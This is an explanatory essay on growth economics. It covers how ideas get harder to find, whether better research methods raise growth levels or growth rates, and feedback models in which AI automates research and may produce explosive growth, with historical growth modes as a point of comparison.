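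Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, according to the final version of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

The table gives results from the 2017 version. A range means the researchers counted research in two ways. They could estimate 1−φ only where the improvement was a percentage growth rate, which excludes the medical cases.

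| What improved | Period | Yearly change in growth per researcher | 1−φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
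| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −5.7% to −0.6% | |
| Heart disease survival | 1968–2011 | −7.2% to −3.7% | |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The chip industry has the smallest positive 1−φ in the table, even though its growth per researcher fell faster than the whole economy's, because 1−φ compares that fall with the progress made. Chip density grew by 35% a year while growth per researcher fell by 7%, and 7/35 is 0.2. In the whole economy, technology grew by only about 1.5% a year while growth per researcher fell by about 5%, which is a much larger ratio. Relative to the progress made, ideas became harder to find more slowly in chips than in the whole economy. Growth per researcher still fell faster in chips because companies used up ideas so quickly, as demand for better chips made it worth hiring more and more researchers.

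### Objections to the estimates

Bloom and colleagues studied individual products because figures for a whole economy can be misleading. Young (1995) showed in *Growth Without Scale Effects* that a larger market may lead firms to develop more kinds of product. If each kind needs its own research, total research can rise without any increase in growth. Growth per researcher could then fall for the economy as a whole while staying constant for each product, such as corn or chips. The case studies found that it fell for every product they covered except cotton, which was an exception by only one of the two measures.

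Conversely, every existing product might become harder to improve while people kept inventing new kinds of product, such as the electric motor after the steam engine. But then the economy as a whole could sustain its growth without ever more researchers, and it has not done so. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on entirely new kinds of product could still be as productive as ever if the amount of such research has not increased, though they consider this unlikely.

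The results for firms are the weakest part because they cover only publicly traded companies that report research spending, and the main sample leaves out firms whose sales shrank over a decade. When Bloom and colleagues included those firms with their growth set at 1%, the sample roughly doubled to 986, and growth per researcher fell 7.9-fold over three decades instead of 9.2-fold. Growth per researcher rose, however, in about 12% of the firms in the three-decade sample, and in cancer research from 1975 until the mid-1980s. Ideas in a young field may become easier to find before they become harder.

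A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes a more basic objection, questioning why a researcher should be expected to produce a constant percentage of growth. Ideas look harder to find by that benchmark. But a 2% increase from 1,000 chairs adds 20 chairs, ten times as many as a 2% increase from 100. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

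Measured by absolute gains instead, chip ideas have become far easier to find. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as one did in 1971. The change of measure matters much less for the whole economy. US total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell by a factor of about 14. The objection is right about chips, where φ is about 0.8 and old ideas help with new ones, but not about the economy as a whole, where φ is below zero and old ideas seem to make new ones harder to find.

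Percentages are the right benchmark for the growth question. A lasting rise in the growth rate requires φ to be at least 1, and every value in the table is below 1 except one of the two cotton estimates.

### What a better research method is worth

The 2017 paper estimates 1−φ at 3.4 for the US economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a threshold from the same line of research that implies about 3.1. With 3.1, an innovation that doubles θ, making every researcher in the country twice as productive, eventually multiplies the technology stock by 2^(1/3.1), which leaves it only about 25% higher than it would have been. With 3.4, the gain is 23%.

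In the chip industry, the same doubling would eventually make chips 2^(1/0.2), or 32, times as dense as they would otherwise have been. But 32 is five doublings, which take ten years under Moore's law. The industry would permanently be ten years ahead, because its research effort takes about ten years to double.

These gains take time to arrive. The next table shows how far the technology stock is above its old path after θ doubles, with 1−φ = 3.1 and λ = 1. Research effort grows by either 4.3% a year, as it did in the United States, or 1%, close to the recent growth rate of the world's population.

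| Years since θ doubled | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort grows by 4.3% a year | 10% | 18% | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Research effort grows by 1% a year | 3% | 7% | 11% | 17% | 25% |

In the first row, growth jumps from 1.4% a year to 2.8%, falls to 2.1% after ten years, and is only 0.1 percentage points above normal after 50 years. In the second row, it jumps from 0.32% to 0.65% and is still 0.46% after 50 years. An economist who saw a new research method followed by 50 years of faster growth could easily mistake this for a growth effect.

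Once growth is close to its old rate, the extra growth fades at the rate λn. Half of it disappears every 69 years if λn is 1% a year, and every 16 years if λn is 4.3%. The fading is faster at the start, when growth is far above its old rate. With λn at 1%, the first half disappears in about 41 years. So level effects are hardest to recognise when research effort grows slowly. That could matter in the coming decades, because populations are growing more slowly and a country can't keep raising the share of its people who do research.

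The 25% figure assumes that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, much of the fall in growth per researcher comes from researchers duplicating each other's work, and 1−φ drops from 3.4 to about 2. Doubling θ then raises the level by about 42%, because each new idea leaves later researchers more to build on. It would permanently raise the growth rate only if φ reached 1.

### A steady stream of better methods

One better research method doesn't raise long-run growth in Jones's model, but a steady stream of them does. If θ itself grows at a constant rate g_θ, long-run growth becomes

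(λn + g_θ)/(1−φ)

The formula follows from the effect of doubling θ once. If θ grows by 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years, and each doubling eventually adds 25% to the technology stock. A gain of 25% every 70 years is about 0.32% a year, which is 1% divided by 3.1.

That would be about a fifth of the growth in US total factor productivity. To produce all of that growth without any increase in research effort, θ would have to keep rising by more than 4% a year, doubling about every 16 years. People who say that better research methods raise growth may have continuing improvements like these in mind, and if so they are right, but the growth fades once the improvements stop.

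People also have to find research methods, and good ones may get harder to find too. If θ follows its own equation with a spillover exponent below 1, a better way of developing research methods raises only the level of θ, and through it only the level of A. Douglas Engelbart's C activity, which improves the process of improvement, would have the same problem as the work below it. Adding more levels doesn't change this as long as each has an exponent below 1.

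### A century of better research tools

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, researchers gained electronic computers, better statistics, automatic laboratory equipment and the internet. Although these are meta-level innovations by almost any test, growth per researcher fell 41-fold over the same period.

The tools may still have helped. Growth per researcher depends on both θ, which the tools should have raised, and the difficulty of finding ideas. If the tools achieved nothing, ideas became 41 times as hard to find, and if they made researchers ten times as productive, ideas became 410 times as hard to find. The data are compatible with both, and nobody has observed the same economy without the tools, so we can conclude only that the tools didn't offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

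The figures count heavily against Romer's equation. With φ = 1 and λ = 1, growth per researcher equals θ, so θ, the effectiveness of the average researcher, must have fallen 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their markets without producing much that is new. Duplicated research could also explain part of the fall. But it is difficult to see how such causes could add up to a factor of 41, especially since they would also have to outweigh the gains from replacing slide rules with computers.

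The more that tools raised θ over the past century, the higher the estimate of 1−φ and the smaller the gain to expect from a further improvement of the same size. The figure of 3.4 assumes that θ did not change. If θ in fact rose by 1% a year, ideas must have become harder to find at 6.3% a year instead of 5.3%, which puts 1−φ at about 4. Doubling θ would then raise the level by about 19% instead of 23%.

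On a more favourable reading of the same record, a stream of meta-level innovations may have held up the growth rate for a century. Growth stayed roughly steady although ideas became much harder to find. If the tools contributed, growth without them would have been lower or would have needed even more researchers. A chart of growth would not show this effect, because it does not show what growth would have been without the tools.

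### Combining old ideas

The idea equation treats φ as a given number. Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory of recombinant growth gives one reason why old ideas might help with new ones. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), people make new ideas by combining old ones, much as growers cross plants, and can then combine each successful new idea with others. Thomas Edison, for example, got the idea of electric home lighting by combining his light bulb with the existing system of distributing gas through pipes.

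The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500. If a fixed share of all pairs turned into useful ideas every year without any effort, φ would be about 2 and the number of ideas would become infinite in finite time.

But researchers still have to test the pairs, and the chemists in Romer's earlier example already had far more mixtures than they could test, so extra ones would not have made them any faster. When researchers can test only so many combinations a year, the flow of new ideas depends on how many they test and how well they choose. So φ can be low even when many combinations are untried, and a tool that helps researchers choose raises θ.

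AI could be such a tool, since it can search fields that a researcher doesn't know. Bazzichi and colleagues modeled how firms would use it. In their model, each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines are. A combination of distant ideas is less likely to work but adds more to knowledge when it does, and it creates more openings for other researchers. A successful firm has a monopoly until another displaces it. AI does a share of the research tasks, and a larger share makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

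As AI does more, firms at first become more ambitious and combine more distant ideas. But AI also helps their competitors, so monopolies don't last as long. Combining distant ideas makes a firm's monopoly even shorter, because it creates openings that attract the rivals that will replace it. Beyond a certain share of automation, firms go back to combining ideas that are closer together.

This doesn't necessarily slow the growth of knowledge. In the main simulation, the distance between the combined ideas peaks when AI does about 80% of the tasks, but knowledge growth keeps rising because successes become more frequent. In an alternative version, distant combinations bring larger gains and create more openings, and new firms interfere with each other less. Distance then peaks at about 25% automation and knowledge growth at about 70%. Beyond that second point, more AI slows growth, even though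 it makes research easier at every step.

These percentages come from parameter values that Bazzichi and colleagues chose to illustrate the mechanism, not from measurements of actual firms, so the 70% figure gives no reason to worry about any particular level of automation. The model does show that a better research tool can slow growth through competition alone.

The model also makes Romer's assumption, so a constant number of firms doing research produces constant exponential growth, and a change in how well they do research permanently raises or lowers the growth rate. If φ is as far below 1 as Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, the same retreat to safer combinations would leave knowledge at a lower level than it would otherwise reach, but wouldn't change its long-run growth rate.

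## Why growth depends on the inputs that help to produce themselves

The idea equation puts all technology into a single stock, A, so a better sofa and a better lathe count equally. But engineers can use lathes to make parts for more lathes, whereas sofas aren't used in production. Economists who distinguish between these kinds of goods have found that an innovation's effect on growth depends on whether the improved good is used to make more of itself, directly or through other goods.

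This second way of classifying innovations is independent of the distinction between object level and meta level. The sofa and the lathe are both object-level innovations, since neither changes how people look for improvements, but they have different places in the chain of production.

### Goods made from one another

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, described an economy in which people make goods mainly from other goods. He had first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. It consists of goods and processes, and each process turns certain amounts of some goods into certain amounts of others in one unit of time, such as a year. Production can be circular, as when farmers need iron to grow wheat and ironworkers need wheat to eat. Von Neumann assumed that doubling the inputs of a process doubles its outputs, that labour and natural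 resources are unlimited, and that people reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life.

Von Neumann asked how fast such an economy grows if all its industries expand in step. He proved that the available processes determine a single expansion factor, which is the largest one technically possible and equals one plus the interest rate. (It can be below 1, if the processes use up more than they produce.)

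In *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960), the economist Piero Sraffa gave an example small enough to work by hand, though he used it to study prices. Farmers turn 280 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain) and 12 tons of iron into 575 quarters of wheat. Ironworkers turn 120 quarters of wheat and 8 tons of iron into 20 tons of iron. The economy ends the year with 175 extra quarters of wheat but no extra iron, so it can't grow evenly.

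If the iron industry were 50% larger, the two industries together would use 460 quarters of wheat and 24 tons of iron, and produce 575 quarters and 30 tons. The output of each good would be 25% larger than the input, so the whole economy could grow by 25% a year. No other mix of the two industries would let both goods grow faster. The rate of profit that Sraffa calculated for this example is also 25%, as von Neumann's result implies.

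Suppose a better furnace yields 25 tons of iron instead of 20 from the same wheat and iron. The highest possible growth rate rises from 25% to 37%, because each ton of iron takes fewer inputs to make, which reduces the inputs needed to grow wheat, which in turn reduces those needed to make iron. The furnace therefore has a growth effect, even though it is a one-time, object-level innovation.

A better way of making jewellery would give people more jewellery, but the highest growth rate for wheat and iron would still be 25%. This is because jewellers use iron and wheat, while neither farmers nor ironworkers use jewellery in their work.

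Sraffa called wheat and iron basic products and jewellery a non-basic one. *Basic and Non-Basic Products* (Roncaglia, 2009) defines a basic product as one that enters every process of production as an input, directly or indirectly. In Sraffa's theory, a better way of making a product changes the rate of profit throughout the economy if the product is basic, but not otherwise. Von Neumann's model has no luxuries, because people reinvest everything they don't need, so we need both theories to explain why the furnace raises growth and better jewellery doesn't.

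An innovation can raise growth in the whole economy only if the improved good helps to produce the other goods as well as itself. Racehorses don't meet this condition. Breeders need racehorses to produce racehorses, but no other industry needs them, so a better breeding method might make the number of racehorses grow faster without increasing growth in wheat or iron output.

### Better machines and better consumer goods

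People in von Neumann's model never decide how much to consume. Sergio Rebelo let them choose in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, a 1990 working paper that became a well-known article in 1991. His basic model has two sectors. The first uses capital (a mix of machines, buildings and human skills) to make more capital. The second uses capital and a fixed amount of land to make consumer goods.

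Suppose each unit of capital used to make more capital produces 0.12 new units a year, 5% of all capital wears out each year, and people discount the future by 3% a year. In the simplest version of the model, capital grows by 12 − 5 − 3 = 4% a year. If doubling the capital used to make consumer goods raises their output by only 41%, because the amount of land is fixed, consumption grows half as fast, at 2% a year.

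An innovation that doubles the productivity of the consumer-goods sector doubles consumption immediately but leaves growth at 2%. It doesn't make the capital-producing sector more productive, and it gives people no reason to save more, because it makes consumption cheaper in the same proportion now and later. More land would also raise the level of consumption without raising its growth rate.

If an innovation instead makes the capital sector a quarter more productive, each unit of capital in that sector makes 0.15 units of new capital, so capital grows by 7% a year and consumption by 3.5%. People initially consume about 11% less, because they move capital out of consumer goods to earn the better return. After seven or eight years they consume more than they would have without the innovation, and the gap keeps growing.

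Rebelo mainly wanted to explain why some countries grow faster than others, and he found the same pattern in taxes. A tax on investment lowers the growth rate, just as getting worse at producing capital would, while a tax on consumption lowers only the level. In his model, saving a larger share of income also permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in the Solow model it raises only the level of income.

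Sustained growth depends on the economy having what Rebelo calls a "core" of capital goods, which people can make without using anything in fixed supply, even indirectly. Capital goods outside the core behave like consumer goods. For example, if greenhouses take up scarce land and toolmakers don't use them, a better greenhouse raises the level of output but not its growth rate.

Another version of the model separates physical capital from skills. Rebelo compares it with Robert Lucas's model, in which teachers produce skills using only skills, so more productive factories have no effect on long-run growth. In Rebelo's version, schools also use physical capital, so factory productivity does affect growth. If physical capital accounts for a tenth of the cost of education and labour for two-thirds of the cost of goods, doubling the productivity of factories raises the return on investment, before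 depreciation, by about 9%, while doubling the productivity of schools raises it by 83%.

Rebelo's class of models depends on a knife-edge assumption much like Romer's φ = 1. Doubling the capital in the core must double the amount of new capital it makes. If it made slightly less than double, growth would slow as capital accumulated, and better capital-making would have only a level effect in the very long run.

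Labour is the most obvious reason the assumption doesn't hold today, since factories need people and people don't multiply in proportion to machines. Robots that could do all the work would remove this constraint. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of full automation, concluded that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then make copies of themselves. This growth wouldn't require machines to invent anything, and it could be very fast while still being exponential rather than singular.

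### What one added link does

A two-good economy shows how an innovation in a consumer good can come to affect the growth rate. Suppose the goods are machine tools and home computers, and both last forever. Tools make more tools, so their stock grows by 2% a year. They also make computers at a rate b = 0.04, so 100 tools make four computers a year.

In the long run there are two computers for every tool, and both stocks grow by 2% a year. If a better production line doubles b, there are eventually four computers for every tool. The number of computers grows faster during the change, but its growth rate then returns to 2% a year, so the better production line has only a level effect.

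Now suppose that toolmakers start to use home computers for design work, and that every 100 computers in the economy lead to one extra tool a year. Let g be the long-run growth rate. The number of computers per tool settles at b/g, and tools then grow at

g = 0.02 + 0.01 × b/g

With b = 0.04, g is 3.2%. With b = 0.08, there are two computers per tool, and g is 2% + 1% × 2 = 4%. The production line is the same innovation as before, but it now raises long-run growth from 3.2% to 4% because of a change in another industry. Its inventor could not have predicted this effect by studying computers alone.

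The size of the effect depends on the strength of the link.

| Extra tools a year per 100 computers | Growth with b = 0.04 | Growth with b = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.01 | 2.02% | 2.04% |
| 0.1 | 2.18% | 2.34% |
| 1 | 3.24% | 4.00% |

By Sraffa's definition, computers are non-basic in the first row and basic in all the others. But in the second row, doubling b adds only 0.02 percentage points to growth, which is too little to detect in economic statistics. Almost every product has some use in making other products, so forecasters need to know how strong the link is as well as whether it exists.

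Although the two goods now help to produce each other, growth in every row rises to its new rate and stays there. Doubling both stocks doubles the number of tools and computers made each year, which leaves the percentage growth rate unchanged.

### A technology that does its own research

Growth can accelerate when a technology adds to research effort as well as to output. Suppose AI programs do all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software. The number of programs that can run at once is the amount of computing hardware, H, times A, because software that is twice as efficient allows twice as many programs on the same machines. Research effort L is then HA, and the idea equation becomes

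dA/dt = θ (HA)^λ A^φ = θ H^λ A^(λ+φ)

The exponent on A has risen from φ to λ + φ. With λ equal to 1, it is higher by exactly 1.

Cunningham and colleagues give a general method for calculating this exponent. They trace every path by which the technology affects the speed of its own improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add the products. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Here, earlier discoveries affect the search directly, with an elasticity of φ. More efficient software also increases research effort, with an elasticity of 1, and research effort increases the flow of discoveries, with an elasticity of λ. The sum is φ + 1 × λ.

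This sum is the feedback strength. If it is above 1, growth speeds up even when hardware and human labour stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, growth slows despite the feedback. If it stays constant at a value above 1, growth also becomes infinite in finite time.

The table applies the formula to two estimates from Bloom and colleagues, with λ = 1. The starting growth rates are 2% a year for the US economy and 35% for chip density.

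| | φ | λ + φ | Growth with a fixed number of human researchers | Growth if the technology does its own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | −2.1 | −1.1 | Halves in 16 years | Halves in 24 years |
| Chips | 0.8 | 1.8 | Halves in 14 years | Infinite in under 4 years |

The −1.1 figure uses the later estimate of 3.1 for 1−φ. The 2017 estimate of 3.4 would give −1.4. With either estimate, a technology with returns like those of the US economy as a whole could do all its own research and still improve ever more slowly. I. J. Good's conclusion that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines designing better machines does not hold for such a technology.

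Setting λ to 1 matters less than it might seem, because a lower λ also implies a lower estimate of 1−φ. In Jones's formula, steady growth is λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of research. So λ is greater than 1−φ, and feedback strength is above 1, exactly when the technology has been growing faster than the research behind it. That was true of chips but not of the US economy as a whole.

The chip result is still not a forecast, because engineers need factories and experiments to improve chips, not just more copies of software. Chip designers have also used computers for decades, so part of the 35% may already come from this feedback, in which case the calculation would count it twice. A program that improves on narrow tests also might not improve at every part of research.

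A billion copies of a researcher may also be unable to divide up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the standard models are implausible because they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are. If the benefit instead shrinks with each doubling, λ falls as software improves. With φ at 0.8, growth would stop accelerating once λ fell below 0.2. The essay still predicts that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

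### Automating research one task at a time

AI programs are unlikely to take over all research at once. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of the subject to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who divided research into tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. For example, a laboratory with unlimited data analysis still needs someone to run the experiments.

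In the extreme case, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. Suppose people do every task, and then machines take over half of them and do those as quickly as needed. The researchers can move to the other half, which doubles the number of people on each remaining task and makes research twice as fast. If machines take over 90% of the tasks, research goes ten times as fast. Better machines can't speed it up further unless they take over more tasks.

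When φ is below 1, a one-time wave of automation, like a one-time rise in θ, raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. But if machines take over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year, research effort grows by about 5% a year even if the number of people stays constant. With 1−φ at 3.1, this would sustain growth of about 1.7% a year, slightly faster than US total factor productivity has grown. Automation would replace population growth as the source of long-run growth, but growth would not accelerate.

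Growth can accelerate when machines do all the research, because no human task limits it. Research effort then depends on capital, which people can accumulate. Better technology raises output, and with a constant saving rate, part of that output becomes more machines for research. If capital grows at the same rate as technology, the exponent on A is 1 + φ, the same as for software that does its own research with λ = 1. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite in finite time in the model.

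Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that singular growth does not require full automation if machines can partly substitute for people. Suppose that doubling the machines used in research multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^κ. When capital again grows in step with technology, growth becomes singular if κ + φ is greater than 1. With φ at 0.8, as in chips, κ would only have to exceed 0.2. With φ at −2.1, κ would have to exceed 3.1, so doubling the machines would have to produce more than eight times as many ideas. The same amount of automation can therefore lead to very different kinds of growth, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

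### Several kinds of research at once

Chip designers use software and programmers use chips, so an estimate of feedback strength for software alone leaves out the benefit of any chip improvements that better software makes possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive.

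Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7%. Without help from the other sector, progress in each would slow down, because both numbers are below 1. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in chips also speeds up software progress by 0.6%. Whether growth accelerates then depends on how much improvements in software speed up chip progress.

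| Increase in the speed of chip progress from 1% better software | Largest eigenvalue | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Slows |
| 0.05% | 0.93 | Slows |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | Can stay steady |
| 0.2% | 1.10 | Speeds up |

The largest eigenvalue summarises the four elasticities in a single number, equivalent to feedback strength for one technology. If both sectors improve in suitable proportions, it is the percentage by which the speed of progress rises for each 1% of improvement. This example also allows a simpler test for acceleration. Software's own elasticity is 0.2 below 1, and that of chips is 0.3 below. Growth accelerates when the product of the two links between the sectors exceeds the product of these shortfalls, 0.06. The links are 0.6 and 0.2, so their product is 0.12 and growth accelerates.

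The links in the economy with tools and home computers can also be described by a matrix (a table of numbers), but this one is linear and its entries are amounts, such as the number of computers each tool makes in a year. Its largest eigenvalue is the growth rate itself. Adding the link raised that rate from 2% to 3.2%, and the better production line raised it to 4%. In the software and chip example, the entries are elasticities, and the largest eigenvalue shows whether the growth rate rises or falls.

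When growth is 3.2%, tools account for 62% of new tools and computers for the other 38%. These shares are the elasticities, so a 1% increase in both stocks raises the number of new tools by exactly 1%. It does the same for new computers. The largest eigenvalue of the elasticity matrix is therefore 1. The better production line raises the growth rate but leaves this eigenvalue at 1, so the growth rate doesn't keep rising. The same is true of any new link in a linear economy, however much it raises the growth rate.

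Davidson and colleagues assume that ideas get harder to find, which on its own would slow growth. Automated research can offset this through two kinds of feedback. One is technological feedback between research sectors, such as software and chips. The other is economic feedback, in which better technology raises output and people spend part of the extra output on more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A network of sectors can therefore grow explosively even when no single sector would do so alone.

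They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, and growth becomes singular within six years. They assumed this level of automation, so the simulation doesn't show when, or whether, AI will be able to do all software research. The six-year figure also depends on the trends holding at levels of technology far beyond any we have data on.

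The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. This is a demanding condition, since the tasks people still do are likely to be the hardest to automate. Trammell and Korinek, the second of whom also worked on the simulation, are more cautious about automating research alone. They conclude that it would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one unless machines also took over production.

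## Whether meta-level innovations caused the great accelerations of the past

Long before any machine did research, growth sped up enormously. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, estimated that the population grew by less than 0.001% a year before farming, by about 0.04% a year between then and AD 1, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. If changes in how people find improvements caused these accelerations, they would be evidence that meta-level innovations are stronger than object-level ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this in 2008.

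### Hanson's test of Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky had written that occasionally "a few tiny little changes manage to hit back to the meta level", such as sex or science, and that everything then goes faster. Hanson's own account of history left the causes of past accelerations largely open. He tracked human capability, measured by population and resource use, and looked for the dates when it began to grow faster. In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, he checked the ranking he attributed to Yudkowsky against history.

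If the ranking was right, growth should have jumped most with natural selection and human culture, and much less with cells, sex, writing and science. Any other jump should have been smaller still.

For biology, Hanson used five events that stand out in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), bacteria that grow in threads (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sex among such cells (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). Only cells and sex could count as changes to the process of evolution, and none of the five is a new optimising process. Human culture is barely noticeable compared with them.

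This is weak evidence, as Hanson partly admitted when he called the fossil record poor. The main problem is that a list of conspicuous fossils doesn't measure how fast anything was improving. Natural selection is also older than the oldest fossils, so they can't show how large a jump it brought. A reader objected that humans are very noticeable, since the large mammals of North America disappeared around the time people arrived.

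Hanson thought the human record allowed a clearer test. Its last three strong transitions were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he found that all three raised the growth rate by a similar factor. If Yudkowsky's supposed ranking were right, the arrival of humans should have raised it by much more than the other two.

Yudkowsky denied that his view was so simple. He replied in *Life's Story Continues* that meta-level changes are rare, so most of the record should consist of object-level innovations that make other innovations possible. He pointed out that little meta-level innovation occurred between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, although brains kept improving. He dismissed two of Hanson's five events, the thread-like bacteria and the cells with a nucleus, with "Meh, so what".

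The second of these may deserve more credit. Another reader noted that such cells contain mitochondria, which supply enough energy to support a much larger genome. A larger genome gives evolution more genetic material to act on, so mitochondria would be an object-level innovation that sped up later ones.

Hanson then agreed that an innovation's "oomph" depends on much more than whether it is meta, including how many new possibilities it opens up. He still thought that meta innovations might well be bigger on average. This narrowed the disagreement between the two men, but the remaining claim is much harder to test. If both kinds of innovation range from small to huge, five fossils and three transitions are too few to show which kind has the higher average.

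### Three modes of growth

Hanson's figures for the human transitions come from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fitted curves to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the past two million years. He assumed that the economy grows exponentially in one mode until a faster mode takes over. The table gives the version he preferred when he revised the paper in 2000. The table's first row describes the growth of the largest animal brains and stands in for the time before there were people.

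| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

The first of the three speed-ups compares brain size with economic output, which Hanson himself wrote aren't directly comparable, although the three speed-ups look similar. The doubling time for hunting also depends heavily on estimates that there were about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

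The 6.3-year doubling time for industry depends on the model, and world product has never doubled that fast. Hanson's preferred curve implied that the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition, and that industry would overtake farming in 2020. At that point world product should have been growing at the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. But *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives doubling times of about 15 years for the period ending in 1975, 20 years for the one ending in 1995, and more than 20 years since then, which means growth of less than 3.5% a year.

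Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together. In this model, the economy moves from farming to a mode that doubles every 58 years, beginning in 1730, and then to one that doubles every 15 years, beginning in 1903. The shift to industry thus happens in two steps, which raise the growth rate about 15 times and then 4 times. The model fits almost as well as Hanson's preferred one, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It also did better when Hanson used only the data up to 1900 to predict growth over the following century. It predicted a 35-fold rise and his preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise, while the actual rise was 37-fold.

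With a doubling time of 15 years, the industrial economy grew about 60 times as fast as the farming economy, which grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy. These two jumps differ by a factor of about four, which is fairly close given that the growth rate rose about 15,000-fold over the whole period. The comparison holds up reasonably well for farming and industry, but it fails for the arrival of humans, the transition that Hanson needed to show was no larger than the others.

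Hanson estimated that if another transition came and resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double every week or two. He didn't claim to know what would cause it, or what exactly had caused the others. He suggested that faster modes hadn't come sooner because each might need the economy to reach a certain size, density or level of technology before it could start.

### More people with the same methods

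Population size has a more direct role in Kremer's model, which explains accelerating growth without any meta-level innovation. Everyone in the model has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of the century. Ten times as many people therefore have ten times as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

Better technology, in turn, leads to more people. Kremer assumes that for most of history, incomes stayed close to the level at which the population neither grows nor shrinks. When farmers found a way to get more from their land, the population grew until income per person fell back to its earlier level.

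In the idea equation, research effort L becomes the whole population, and Kremer's simplest version sets both λ and φ to 1, so technology grows at rate θL. If land accounts for a third of production, income per person is proportional to A/L^(1/3). For income per person to stay constant, the population must grow about 3% for each 1% rise in A, so it grows at rate 3θL. Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which is singular growth.

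Kremer doesn't need Romer's assumption that φ is exactly 1. In his model, the technology stock affects its own growth directly, with an elasticity of φ, and through the number of people, with an elasticity of 3. Feedback strength is therefore φ + 3, which is 4 with φ = 1 and 3 with φ = 0, both well above the threshold of 1.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had drawn attention to the pattern in 1960. David Roodman's report for Open Philanthropy recounts that they extended the trend in world population since the birth of Jesus and, evidently joking, predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller model avoids an infinite population because incomes eventually rise too fast for population growth to keep up, and richer people have fewer children. Additional technology then no longer produces a proportional increase in inventors.

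His figures give a rough check on whether people became better at finding improvements. In the simple model, population growth divided by population equals 3θ. The last column of the table shows this ratio, which should rise if θ rose.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth afterwards | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
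| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |

Between the first and last rows, the population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 7,000-fold. The growth rate per billion people varied widely but showed no lasting rise, even though people acquired writing, printing and science. This ratio was highest when farming was spreading.

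The table shows that the acceleration can be explained without an increase in θ. Those inventions may still have helped the search by making up for part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, like the research tools of the last century. Population growth also understates technological progress after about 1800, because incomes were rising too.

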